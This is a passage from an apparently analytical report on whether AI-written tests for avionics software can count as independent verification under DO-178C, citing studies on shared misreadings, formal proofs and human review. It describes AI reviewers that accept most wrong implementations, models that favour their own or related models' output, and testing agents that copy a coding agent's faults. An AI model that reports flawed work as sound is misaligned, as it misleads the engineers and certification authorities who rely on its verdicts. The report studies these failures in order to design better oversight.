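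The checker can't detect a mistake in the translation from the programming language into logic. To catch such mistakes, Kind 2 translates the program with two separate translators and proves that the results are equivalent. *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers* compares this to DO-178C's dissimilar software. As with dissimilar software, the two translators could share a mistake.

An AI model is a poor choice for translating code into a formal model. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a blog post from a verification company, describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of a particular database's code. Claude returned essentially the model from a well-known paper on the algorithm, and that model had little to do with the database. In the same benchmark, leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax but around 46% on conformance to the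 actual code.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) avoids this problem. Conventional tools translate the program into Lean, the specifications come from existing libraries, and AI systems write only the proofs. An avionics applicant could divide the work the same way, but would have to write the specifications.

### What AI-written proofs have covered so far

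In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published the largest set of AI-written proofs about existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Engineers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. The project turned the fuzz tests into formal specifications. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof, covering all inputs up to 64 megabytes, and in the process found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

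The 180 million lines of proof are too many for people to review, but a checker makes that review unnecessary. Because the proofs are about machine instructions, they also don't depend on whether the compiler preserved a property of the source code. An avionics applicant would still have to test on the target computer, because the proofs depend on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

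However, the properties required little interpretation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that a program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The faulty gear program never crashes either, so proofs of this kind support robustness and part of A-5.6, but not compliance with a requirement. The project also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the method's published standard. That comes closer to an avionics requirement, although few low-level requirements have had as many readers as an internet standard.

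AdaCore advertises that GNAT Foundry, which uses SPARK for its proofs, "proves every line". An applicant would need to ask AdaCore what the tool proves about each line, because SPARK can prove that a calculation never overflows or that a function meets its contract. Only the contract proof bears on whether the gear warning sounds at the right time, and its value as independent evidence depends on who wrote the contract.

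#### Requirements for aerospace controls

*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) studied the translation of English requirements into formal statements. The study used 58 requirements from nine control systems in a Lockheed Martin benchmark, including an airspeed monitor and an autopilot's mode logic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each requirement into assertions in C. A conventional tool, ESBMC, then searched for inputs that would violate them.

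Of the 58 results, 46 were logically equivalent to properties that people had written earlier. ESBMC finished verifying 27, the same number as NASA's CoCoSim tool, and most of the others ran out of computing time. The programs had at most 251 lines, so computing limits could be severe for larger ones.

Some differences came from the documents. One document described a fault as any difference between three redundant signals, while the code took a majority vote and flagged the signal that disagreed. Claude formalized the oversimplified description. In another case, the people made a mistake that Claude didn't. They connected a constant to the wrong place, and their tool would have ignored inputs above 50. This somewhat supports having a person and an AI model check each other, as in the mixed pairs Almeida and colleagues studied.

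The study doesn't measure how well a second agent would do without seeing the code, because Claude received the C program along with each requirement and used the program's variable names in its specifications. An agent that sees the code while writing assertions might copy the code's faults, as test-writing agents do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, so the result of 46 out of 58 probably understates what current models can do.

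### When the misreading moves into the specification

Suppose that one agent misreads the gear requirement while writing the code, and another agent of the same family misreads it in the same way while writing the contract:

```
gear_warning == (low_approach && !nose_locked && !left_locked && !right_locked)
```

The faulty program meets this contract. The proof is valid and the checker accepts it, yet the warning stays silent when the nose wheel is locked and the main wheels are up. An agent that read "for 200 ms" as four samples would likewise write a contract for four. A more rigorous checker wouldn't help in either case.

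A specification can also be too weak and permit results nobody wants. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives an example in C. A function adds two numbers from a list and stores the sum at a location the caller chooses. An AI-based tool wrote a contract for it, and the verifier reported a full proof. But if the caller chooses the second number's own location, the function overwrites that number before reading it. With 3 and 5 in the list, the result is then 6 instead of 8, which the contract allows. The paper's own method, which uses conventional analysis to extract information about memory from the code, produced error-free specifications of memory use for 92.9% of 84 functions.

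An impossible precondition makes any conclusion provable. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from another study, in which an AI model had to formalize a false step in a calculation. The step started from 3^x = 5 and wrongly concluded that 3^(x+2) is 51 instead of 45. The AI model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the starting equation, so the false step became provable. An applicant can guard against this error by having a tool search for an input that satisfies the precondition.

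AI models' error rate in writing specifications depends heavily on the task. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark for verified programs. Low-level requirements are probably more like clear programming problems than advanced mathematics. Even so, a 1.2% error rate would mean about 60 wrong contracts in a program with 5,000 requirements.

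### Replies to the objection

#### Specifications are shorter to review

A reviewer of a proved program can skip the code and the proof and read only the specification. This saves a lot of work when a short specification, such as "the program is never in error state E1", covers a long program. But low-level requirements in avionics are often nearly as detailed as the code. The gear contract is about as long as the program it describes, and a reviewer who shares the misreading will approve either.

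Formal specifications can be hard to review even when they are short. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used three AI agent systems to audit the reference specifications in CLEVER and found arguable errors in 80 of 161, all of which the benchmark's authors had accepted. An expert's approval therefore doesn't guarantee that a contract is correct. Review by another AI model has limits too. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

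#### Engineers can run and test specifications

Many contracts are executable, so an engineer can enter wheel positions and see whether the gear contract requires a warning, without reading logical notation. A tool could also print that contract as a table of sixteen cases. The row with the nose wheel locked and the main wheels up would show "silence", which a pilot or systems engineer could recognize as wrong. For larger functions, someone has to choose the cases, and the problem of weak test inputs returns.

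If a person outside the pair of agents writes tests from the high-level requirements, those tests can also expose a faulty program that has a valid proof.

#### People can write the specification

If a person writes the formal specification, the coding agent's misreading of a requirement does not carry over into the standard its code is checked against. *VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024) tried this on 15 contest problems. People supplied the formal specifications, an AI model wrote C programs, and a verifier sent each failure back to the model. The method produced verified programs for 13 problems, even though it used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. The study included only problems without loops that an expert could specify within three hours.

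Writing contracts for 5,000 low-level requirements would take about three person-years, even at one hour each. Some of that time would replace work the applicant already does, since engineers have to write low-level requirements and would no longer need most of the low-level tests. But few avionics engineers write formal contracts every day, and whoever writes one can still misread the high-level requirement.

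It takes less work to have a person and an agent write contracts separately and let a tool compare them. For a function as simple as the gear warning, the tool can either prove that the contracts are equivalent or return an input on which they differ. If the person and the agent read "not locked down" differently, the comparison would reveal it without anybody having to think of the right test. A match still wouldn't prove that both had understood the requirement, and two agents of one family would agree on a wrong contract more often than a person and an agent would.

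### Other fixed checks

A conventional checking tool can't share an AI model's misreading, because it doesn't read the English requirement. For the same reason, it can't check whether the program does what the requirement's author wanted. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The gear fault is a logic bug like this, since the program runs normally and gives a plausible answer.

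| Check | Objectives it can help to satisfy | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Coding-standard checker | Conformance to standards (A-5.4) | That the code meets its requirements |
| Sound static analysis | Parts of accuracy and consistency (A-5.6), such as overflow, stack use and worst-case timing | That the code meets its requirements (A-5.1) |
| Coverage tool | Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage (A-7.5 to A-7.7) | That the expected results are right (A-7.1) |
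| Comparison with a reference implementation | Compliance of the executable program (A-6.1, A-6.3), if the reference is right | Behaviour for which the reference is wrong or silent |

Static analysis examines a program without running it. *Relation to safety standards*, from the tool vendor AbsInt, explains that sound methods can completely satisfy some objectives, while others may also need testing. Airbus analyses its executable programs this way to find their worst-case execution time and maximum stack use. At level A, the accuracy and consistency of the source code must be verified independently, so a qualified analyser could do part of the second engineer's work.

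Comparison with a reference implementation is the only check in the table that could expose the gear fault, because the reference supplies expected results. An old, well-tested warning computer would sound the alarm with only the nose wheel locked, the new program would not, and the comparison would show the difference. For a new function, someone has to write the reference, and an agent from the same model family could repeat the coding agent's misreading in it.

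## Can human review make AI-written tests independent?

Human review can supply the second interpretation of the requirements that two agents from one model family may lack, but only if the reviewer works out the expected results from the requirements. Reviewers who only check results an agent has already filled in miss many of the wrong ones. In the experiment closest to this task, programmers rejected only about half of the incorrect AI-written checks they saw.

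Human review is the most available route today because it requires nothing new from the authority. AI agents draft the test cases and procedures, and an engineer who did not direct the coding reviews each one against its requirement. Because a person verifies all the output, the testing agent does not need to be qualified, and the arrangement fits EASA's wording about tool outputs that are "fully and independently verified".

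### Whether reviewing a test counts as writing it

A review of the tests and their results can help satisfy the first four objectives in table A-7, from correct test procedures (A-7.1) to coverage of the low-level requirements (A-7.4). If the reviewer had no part in producing the tests, the review also provides the independence that these objectives require at level A.

The review's benefit is less clear for table A-6, where the applicant shows that the program complies with its low-level requirements (A-6.3) and is robust (A-6.4). According to LDRA's summary of discussion paper 19, independence for these two objectives depends on who developed the low-level tests.

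An applicant could argue that the reviewer is effectively the author. Engineers have long adapted test cases from templates and earlier projects, and the author is whoever decides that a case is right, even if someone else typed it. A reviewer who can rewrite any expected result, and who signs off on the rest, makes that decision. DO-178C also allows an engineer to independently verify that source code complies with its requirements just by reading it.

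The opposing argument is that the rule on test authors would be pointless if review were enough. The committee could have let programmers write their own low-level tests and had a colleague check them. At level A, objective A-7.1 already requires that check, yet DO-178C still calls for a different author. Writing a test also involves turning "not locked down" into an output for each combination of wheels, whereas a reviewer who sees "silence" next to "nose wheel locked" only has to find it reasonable.

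The opposing argument fits the text better, but it is much weaker if the reviewer derives each expected result, because that reviewer has then done the part of the author's work that the rule is meant to protect.

The answer also affects how many engineers a level A project needs. Suppose one engineer directs both agents and a second reviews the tests:

| | Separate authors for code and low-level tests (levels A and B) | Independent check of the test procedures (level A) |
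|---|---|---|
| Reviewing does not count as writing | Not met | Met by the second engineer |
| Reviewing counts as writing | Met by the second engineer | Needs a third engineer |

One review cannot do both jobs, because nobody can independently check tests they wrote. The applicant can avoid hiring a third engineer by having the second engineer direct the testing agent. The first engineer, who then has no part in writing the tests, can check the test procedures.

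### How many errors reviewers find

There is little research on people reviewing AI-written tests. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, found that only 11 of 83 studies used human review to decide whether a test's verdict was right.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are statements about what the output must be. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who did well. AI-written explanations didn't improve accuracy, and incomplete ones made people more confident.

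One function in the study returns the elements that two lists have in common, listing each once. The faulty assertion expected some elements to appear more than once. It covered sorting and membership in both lists, as the description did, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the fault, while 92% accepted the correct version. In a follow-up with ten developers who thought aloud, many compared the assertion with the description clause by clause. This works well when a clause is missing but badly when every clause is present and one means something slightly different, as in the gear warning.

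The programmers were given a correct implementation of each function, which a test reviewer may not have. But they were paid volunteers who spent about two minutes on each assertion, and none worked under DO-178C with checklists and training. Avionics engineers may well do better, though an applicant would need evidence of that.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Each participant completed six Python tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%.

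People also miss many errors when they review code without AI. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted faults and other quality problems in small programs and asked 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals, to review the code. Those who worked without AI found a median of 50% of the planted problems. A human tester has a separate chance to find what the code reviewer missed, and the project loses that chance if review replaces test writing.

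In the earlier illustration, using one model for both code and tests led to 80 shared misreadings in 5,000 requirements. If reviewers caught 49% of them, about 41 would remain, compared with two if independent agents had been used. Real reviewers could do better or worse.

### Volume and time

AI agents can write tests much faster than people can review them. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of developers, 84.3% of frequent AI users said AI had not reduced the time they spent on code review. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said review had become more burdensome because of more and larger changes and pressure to be productive. They linked this burden to fatigue and to shallow or missed reviews.

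Finding an error takes time. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers who correctly rejected a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who wrongly accepted one took 97. Dissanayake and colleagues found a wider gap. Their participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. At the 123 seconds from Kaufman and Murali's experiment, reviewing 400 test cases would take almost 14 hours. An engineer who approves them all in four hours spends 36 seconds on each, on average.

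An auditor could therefore learn more from the time spent on each test than from the reviewer's signature or stated confidence. A long review can still be poor, but 36 seconds is hardly enough time to work out the result for several combinations of wheels.

A long run of correct tests may also make reviewers less alert. In the same study, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second group is very small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But most tests in a real project will be right, and a reviewer could approve hundreds before seeing a wrong one.

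An applicant could counter this by planting wrong expected results among the drafts and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Participants in the study resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions did. Practice may explain part of that improvement. Planting errors would also give the authority a measured detection rate, if the planted errors resemble real misreadings. A reviewer who catches every misspelled variable could still accept a test that expects four samples when whoever wrote the airspeed requirement meant five. The applicant would have to record each planted error and remove it before the tests count as evidence.

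### Three ways to divide the work

#### The person writes the expected results first

In this arrangement, the agent proposes inputs, such as "low approach, nose wheel locked, main wheels up", and hides its expected result. The engineer reads the requirement and enters "warning" or "silence". A simple program compares the two answers, and the engineer investigates any difference.

The literature summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) supports this order. Asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance on it. The engineer also has to settle the awkward cases, such as the fourth consecutive sample in the airspeed check.

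It also makes good use of the agent. In the software repair experiments by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, models were better at choosing inputs than at judging outputs. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) compared a group that wrote tests with AI support to an earlier group that wrote them by hand. The AI-supported group wrote 1,780 tests and found 33 distinct defects, while the manual group wrote 1,301 tests and found 24. About 9% of the AI-supported group's tests raised false alarms, compared with 10% of the manual group's. The groups took part at different times, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

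The engineer still depends on the agent's choice of inputs, which may miss cases where two readings of a requirement differ. The engineer should therefore be able to add inputs, preferably writing down a few before seeing the agent's list.

#### The person writes a sample of tests blind

An engineer can write complete tests for a random sample of requirements without seeing the agent's tests. Running both sets on the code and comparing their expected results shows how often the agent's tests missed something.

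Sampling measures the problem well but removes little of it. With 80 shared misreadings in 5,000 requirements, a sample of 300 would contain about five. Finding them would show the applicant that something was badly wrong, but about 75 would remain outside the sample. If the engineer found none in the sample, the applicant could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of the requirements, or 50, had a shared misreading that this engineer would notice.

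Blind sampling also leaves most tests with their original author, so it can't satisfy the rule on test authors for the whole program. It could help an applicant decide whether lighter review is defensible elsewhere. An engineer might prefer to sample requirements that involve timing or contain several negatives, where misreadings seem more likely. That would probably find more errors per hour, but the result would no longer estimate the error rate for the whole program.

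#### The person reviews only disagreements

Human review adds almost nothing to the verification that two agents provide by themselves if an engineer looks only where the agents disagree, usually where a test fails. This arrangement could save the applicant the most labour, but DO-178C already requires the applicant to explain failed tests, and the engineer would never see a misreading that both agents share because it produces no disagreement.

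Using models from different developers would alert the engineer to some more misreadings, but to none of the 47 that an equally accurate pair still shared in the earlier illustration.

The next table compares the arrangements for the case with 80 shared misreadings. It assumes that each agent also misreads about 20 requirements that the other reads correctly, and that the tests include an input that exposes each misreading.

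| Arrangement | Requirements the person examines | Shared misreadings among them | How many the person would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every test with the agent's result visible | 5,000 | 80 | About 39, at Kaufman and Murali's rate |
| Write every expected result first | 5,000 | 80 | All except those the person also misreads |
| Write tests blind for a random sample | 300 | About 5 | All except those the person also misreads |
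| Review only disagreements | About 40 | 0 | None |

Writing the expected results first takes about as much work as a review in which the engineer actually checks each one. It takes more work than a quick review, but the experiments give the least reason to trust quick reviews. Many test cases for one requirement also depend on the same decision, so once an engineer has decided what "not locked down" means, they can fill in the remaining rows quickly.

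### When the reviewer uses an AI assistant

Reviewers with thousands of tests to check will want AI help. Suppose a reviewer asks an assistant whether silence is right when only the nose wheel is locked. If the assistant is from the same model family as the agents, it may well repeat their misreading. A reviewer who accepts its answer signs the record without having interpreted the requirement independently.

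#### Whether models favour their own work

A model may also judge its own work too kindly, although this is hard to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To account for this, *Style, Not Self* (2026) had other models judge the same pairs of programs. Claude Haiku chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek itself chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from a preference for documented code. When only one program had a descriptive comment, Claude chose that program 84% of the time. After the researchers put all the code into a standard form, no significant preference for a model's own code remained.

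An AI model's preference can extend to the output of other models in its family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a positive bias towards the other model's output in nine of twelve pairings among Qwen models. These models judged tasks that combine images and text, so the result is only weak evidence about tests. An applicant can reduce the risk with little effort by removing comments and standardizing the format before an AI model reviews the tests. That would not help with a shared misreading, which affects the expected result rather than the style.

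#### How well models review

Even an unbiased assistant may be a poor reviewer. Cuadron and Gupta had ten current models each review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. The models could write and run tests, but their verdicts were right only 53% of the time on average. The lenient models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The strict models, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations. A lenient assistant would falsely reassure the reviewer, and a strict one might raise thousands of false alarms in a program with 5,000 requirements.

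In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a second AI session review and rewrite solutions to 116 programming problems without running them. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired three of its own solutions and broke three others. The pass rate of GPT-5.5's solutions rose from 72% to 84% when GPT-5.5 reviewed them, and to 90% when Claude reviewed them instead. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired three and broke thirteen. A different developer's model is therefore not automatically a better reviewer, and a reviewing assistant should not have permission to edit the tests.

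Some evidence supports combining models for review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by fresh Claude sessions found 43% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from using different models.

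#### When the reviewer sees the assistant's answer

The order of work matters for AI-written reviews as much as for AI-written tests. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from a ChatGPT review kept most of its comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. They found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as developers without AI, and saved no time. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished reviewing. The experiment used GPT-4. A better model might find more problems, but its suggestions would probably still draw attention away from other lines.

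Engineers may not choose to enter the expected results before reading the assistant's comments. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first. An applicant would do better to have the review software withhold the comments until the engineer has entered the expected results, and log the order of the two steps.

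Labelling tests as AI-written is unlikely to be enough. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two AI-written security fixes, then falsely told them that a person had written one. Some participants switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the label. In a vendor's presentation, *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres (2025) recommends tracking every AI-written item and its review status. That record would help an auditor find tests that nobody has reviewed, even if the label does little to make reviewers more careful.

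#### What an assistant of the same family can safely do

Under the wording of DO-178C, the reviewer is still a different person from the developer, whichever assistant the reviewer uses. But relying on the assistant to interpret a requirement partly defeats the purpose of independence. Using it to find problems in the tests does much less harm. For example, it might identify a sensor fault that no test covers, or a test that gets its expected result by calling the function it is supposed to check. Seres gives an example of the second problem, a test that can never fail. The reviewer can confirm either problem by looking at the tests, without trusting the assistant's reading of the requirement.

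A less obvious risk is that an AI assistant may direct the reviewer to the wrong requirement. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that if an agent links a change to the wrong issue, the summaries and analysis that follow will be wrong too. A reviewer of the gear tests should therefore open the approved requirement directly rather than rely on an assistant's summary of it.

A team at the chip maker NVIDIA has set similar limits in the car industry. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes an AI tool that reviews software requirements but can't change them, and whose findings "must not be used as sole evidence" that the requirements are adequate. The team tunes it to raise too many alarms, because engineers who come to trust a tool that rarely raises them may stop looking for what it misses. In test review, though, false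 alarms also lead people to ignore a tool. An applicant could limit both problems by having the engineer record the expected results first and then look only at the alarms that contradict them.

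## What would have to change for such tests to be accepted?

An applicant can already use AI-written tests if engineers remain the authors and verify everything the agents produce. To get certification credit for the testing agent's own work, the applicant would need much better evidence about misreadings shared by the coding and testing agents, and probably new guidance on how an authority should judge that evidence.

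At the June 2026 workshop, Charrier argued for keeping a human in the loop. According to the ELISA Project's account of the workshop, users should also claim no credit for AI output until the qualification standards cover it.

### A plan that needs no new rules

The applicant would describe the arrangement in its Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which tells the authority how the project will comply, and give the details in the Software Verification Plan. The entries below are invented examples for a level A program that contains the gear warning.

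| Entry | What the plan would state |
|---|---|
| Responsibility for the code | The coding engineer directs the coding agent, checks its code and signs as the developer. |
| Responsibility for the tests | The testing engineer directs the testing agent, signs as the author of the tests and takes no part in the code. |
| What the coding agent may see | Approved requirements, the software architecture and the coding standard. No test cases or expected results. |
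| What the testing agent may see | Approved requirements, the interface in the design description and the testing standard. No source code, and none of the coding agent's logs or notes. |
| Questions about meaning | Both agents send questions to the requirement's author, who answers by correcting the requirement. |
| Expected results | The testing engineer enters a result for every test case before the software reveals the agent's. |
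| Frozen versions | The exact model, settings, instructions and tools of each agent. Any change goes through configuration control. |
| Records | All instructions, questions and drafts, including discarded tests, and the time at which the engineer entered each result. |
| Verification of the output | The testing engineer reviews the code. The coding engineer, or preferably a third engineer, checks the test procedures and results. |
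| Credit claimed for the agents | None. |

The testing engineer should finish the tests before reviewing the source code. An engineer who has just read the faulty gear code may carry its interpretation into the expected results, much as the models in *On the risk of coding before testing* did.

The interface requires similar care. The testing agent needs the names of variables such as `nose_locked`, and the easiest way to provide them is to hand over a file of declarations from the coding agent. If that file also declares `all_wheels_unlocked`, it exposes the testing agent to the coding agent's misreading. The team can avoid this by taking the names from the design description, which engineers approve before coding starts.

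The plan must also specify what happens when a test fails. In the experiment by Sion and April, the coding agent received the input, the observed behaviour and the guarantee that the program had violated, but not the test itself. The verifying agent could demonstrate a defect but not repair it. The coding agent could also dispute a failure, and this exposed a fault in the researchers' test software, which could not run one common style of test and recorded every such test as a failure. The researchers discovered the fault only after the coding agent refused to change correct code. It accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. An applicant should also let the coding engineer dispute failures, and have the requirement's author settle disputes about what the requirement means.

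Freezing the model matters less in this plan than it would for a qualified tool, because the authority relies on the engineers' verification. If the supplier withdraws a version during the project, the team can continue with its successor. The team can still use the record of versions to find every test that a faulty version drafted.

No authority has to approve a new means of compliance for this plan, but the applicant would be wise to discuss the plan with the authority early. EASA recommends non-binding technical exchanges about new uses of AI, to avoid surprises late in certification. The applicant and the authority can settle a point formally through an issue paper in the United States or a certification review item in Europe, both described in *How to consider the Abstraction Layer within the current regulatory framework* (EASA and FAA, 2024). An issue paper or review item records how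 an authority resolved a question on a particular project, so the next applicant may have to argue the point again.

### How the plan differs between levels

| Level | Engineers | Tests that the agent drafts | Who decides the expected results | Who checks the test procedures and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two, preferably three | From high-level and low-level requirements | The testing engineer | Someone other than the testing engineer |
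| B | Two | From high-level and low-level requirements | The testing engineer, though the coding engineer may do so for robustness tests | The testing engineer may |
| C | One is enough | From high-level and low-level requirements | The engineer who directs both agents | The same engineer |
| D | One is enough | From high-level requirements | The engineer who directs both agents | The same engineer |

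At level A, the plan goes beyond DO-178C by also assigning the high-level tests to the testing engineer, because the coding agent took no part in the discussions that justify letting a programmer write them. A level B applicant could do the same for high-level tests and robustness tests with little extra work, since the testing engineer is already working on those requirements.

At levels C and D, where one engineer may do everything, the easiest protection is for the engineer to write down the expected results before the coding agent starts, so that the code can't influence them. At level D the records can also be shorter, since the applicant has no low-level tests to account for.

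### A trial with seeded misreadings

This plan saves typing but not much thinking, because an engineer still works out every expected result. To drop that step, the applicant would have to show that the testing agent catches the coding agent's misreadings about as often as an independent engineer does. A trial could measure this:

1. Engineers collect low-level requirements from finished projects. For each one, the author confirms the meaning and the team supplies a program known to be correct.
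2. Someone outside the trial adds a program with one realistic misreading, such as a gear warning that waits for all three wheels to be unlocked, or a sensor check that counts four samples instead of five.
3. The frozen testing agent writes tests from each requirement without seeing either program. Engineers who have seen neither program do the same.
4. The team runs all the tests on both programs. A misreading counts as caught if at least one test fails on the misread program and passes on the correct one.
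5. The team compares the number of misses with a pass mark that the applicant and the authority agreed in advance.

Avionics engineers already use seeded faults to evaluate generated tests. Lalchandani, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace*, inserted single faults into sample design models and checked whether automatically generated tests detected them. The faults were changes to a design model, so the experiment didn't measure whether a tester would misread a requirement.

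Sion and April offer a better template for the trial's rules. Before their main experiment, they registered the models, settings, budgets and two hypotheses, along with a digital fingerprint of every frozen file. They also rejected any seeded fault that a small set of ordinary tests could detect. Even so, 34 of their 46 faults did not distinguish the coding agent's own tests from those of a fresh session, mostly because both caught them. An applicant's excellent score would therefore show very little if the trial were filled with faults that everybody catches.

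#### Where the misreadings come from

Problem reports from earlier projects are a good source of requirements that people misread. But a testing agent might catch all of those misreadings and still repeat the coding agent's. The most relevant seeds are therefore requirements that the frozen coding agent has misread.

If the coding agent misreads 2% of requirements, the team needs about 15,000 requirements with an agreed meaning to collect 300 real misreadings as seeds. With a better agent that misreads 0.5%, it needs 60,000. Most applicants would therefore have to combine a few real misreadings with many invented or historical ones, and should report the results for each kind separately.

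A few real misreadings are enough to expose a serious problem. In the earlier illustration, where one model wrote both the code and the tests, the tests missed 80% of the code's misreadings. An agent with that miss rate would have about a four-in-a-million chance of missing at most one misreading out of ten. It makes sense to run this small test first and stop if the agent fails it.

#### How many trials are enough

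If the agent misses none of 300 independent misreadings, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. The applicant can allow some misses by running a larger trial:

| Misses allowed | Misreadings needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Misreadings needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

The smallest trial, which uses 299 misreadings and allows no misses, takes the least work but often fails good agents. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of passing it, compared with a 98% chance of passing the trial that uses 1,049 misreadings and allows five misses.

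The applicant has to choose a row of the table before starting the trial. Suppose it plans for 299, sees one miss, and then extends the trial to 473 because the table allows one miss at that size. An agent with a true miss rate of 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that figure.

A bound of 1% would be useful in practice. If the coding agent misreads 100 of a program's 5,000 requirements, fewer than one misreading would get past the tests on average. But DO-330's yardstick is the manual process, and the engineers may not reach 1% themselves. A comparison with engineers on the same misreadings would apply that yardstick directly. The number of misreadings it needs is roughly

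n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²,

where *m* is how much worse than the engineers the agent may be, and *d* is the share of misreadings that only one of them misses. The two constants give a 5% risk of passing an agent that is worse by the full margin and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. If the agent and the engineers each miss 10%, and their misses are unrelated, *d* is 0.18. A margin of five percentage points then takes about 445 misreadings, and a margin of two points takes about 2,800. At an hour per requirement, the engineers' share of the smaller comparison is about eleven working weeks.

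All these figures assume that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Suppose instead that 300 misreadings come from 60 phrases, each used in five requirements, and that results for the same phrase have a correlation of 0.5. The earlier correction for correlated tests divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The trial is then equivalent to one with 100 independent misreadings, and a perfect score supports an upper bound of only 3% on the miss rate.

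The pass mark should also limit false alarms, or an agent could catch misreadings by writing tests that nearly any program fails. In Sion and April's experiment, only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifying agents' tests required something the specification did not. But even after the researchers repaired their test software, tests from the most thorough arrangement would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases.

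#### Why a pass may not carry over

A trial result applies only to the pair of agents tested. If the applicant replaces the coding agent, the new one will misread different requirements, so the old result no longer describes how many misreadings the testing agent misses, even if the testing agent is unchanged. A new version of the testing agent also puts the result in doubt, because retraining may have changed how it interprets requirements.

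Changing the project can matter as much as changing the model. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models judged the correct behaviour for ten real software bugs. Neither the ambiguity nor the technicality of a requirement predicted their scores. The paper suggests that familiarity with the subject may matter more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.20 and 0.55 on a bug about choosing a number type, and between 0.60 and 1.00 on one about a table of characters. Ten bugs are far too few to rule out an effect of ambiguity. Still, an applicant shouldn't assume that an agent that passed on landing-gear requirements will pass on fuel-management requirements just because both sets are clearly written.

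The applicant could run a smaller trial after each change, for example with 59 fresh misreadings from the new project, and require that none be missed. The applicant should not reuse the old misreadings, because engineers may have tuned the agent's instructions to them and a newer model may have seen them in training.

### A definition that names shared origin

Under DO-178C's definition, verification is independent if the verifier did not develop the item, even if the verifier and the developer relied on the same source to understand it.

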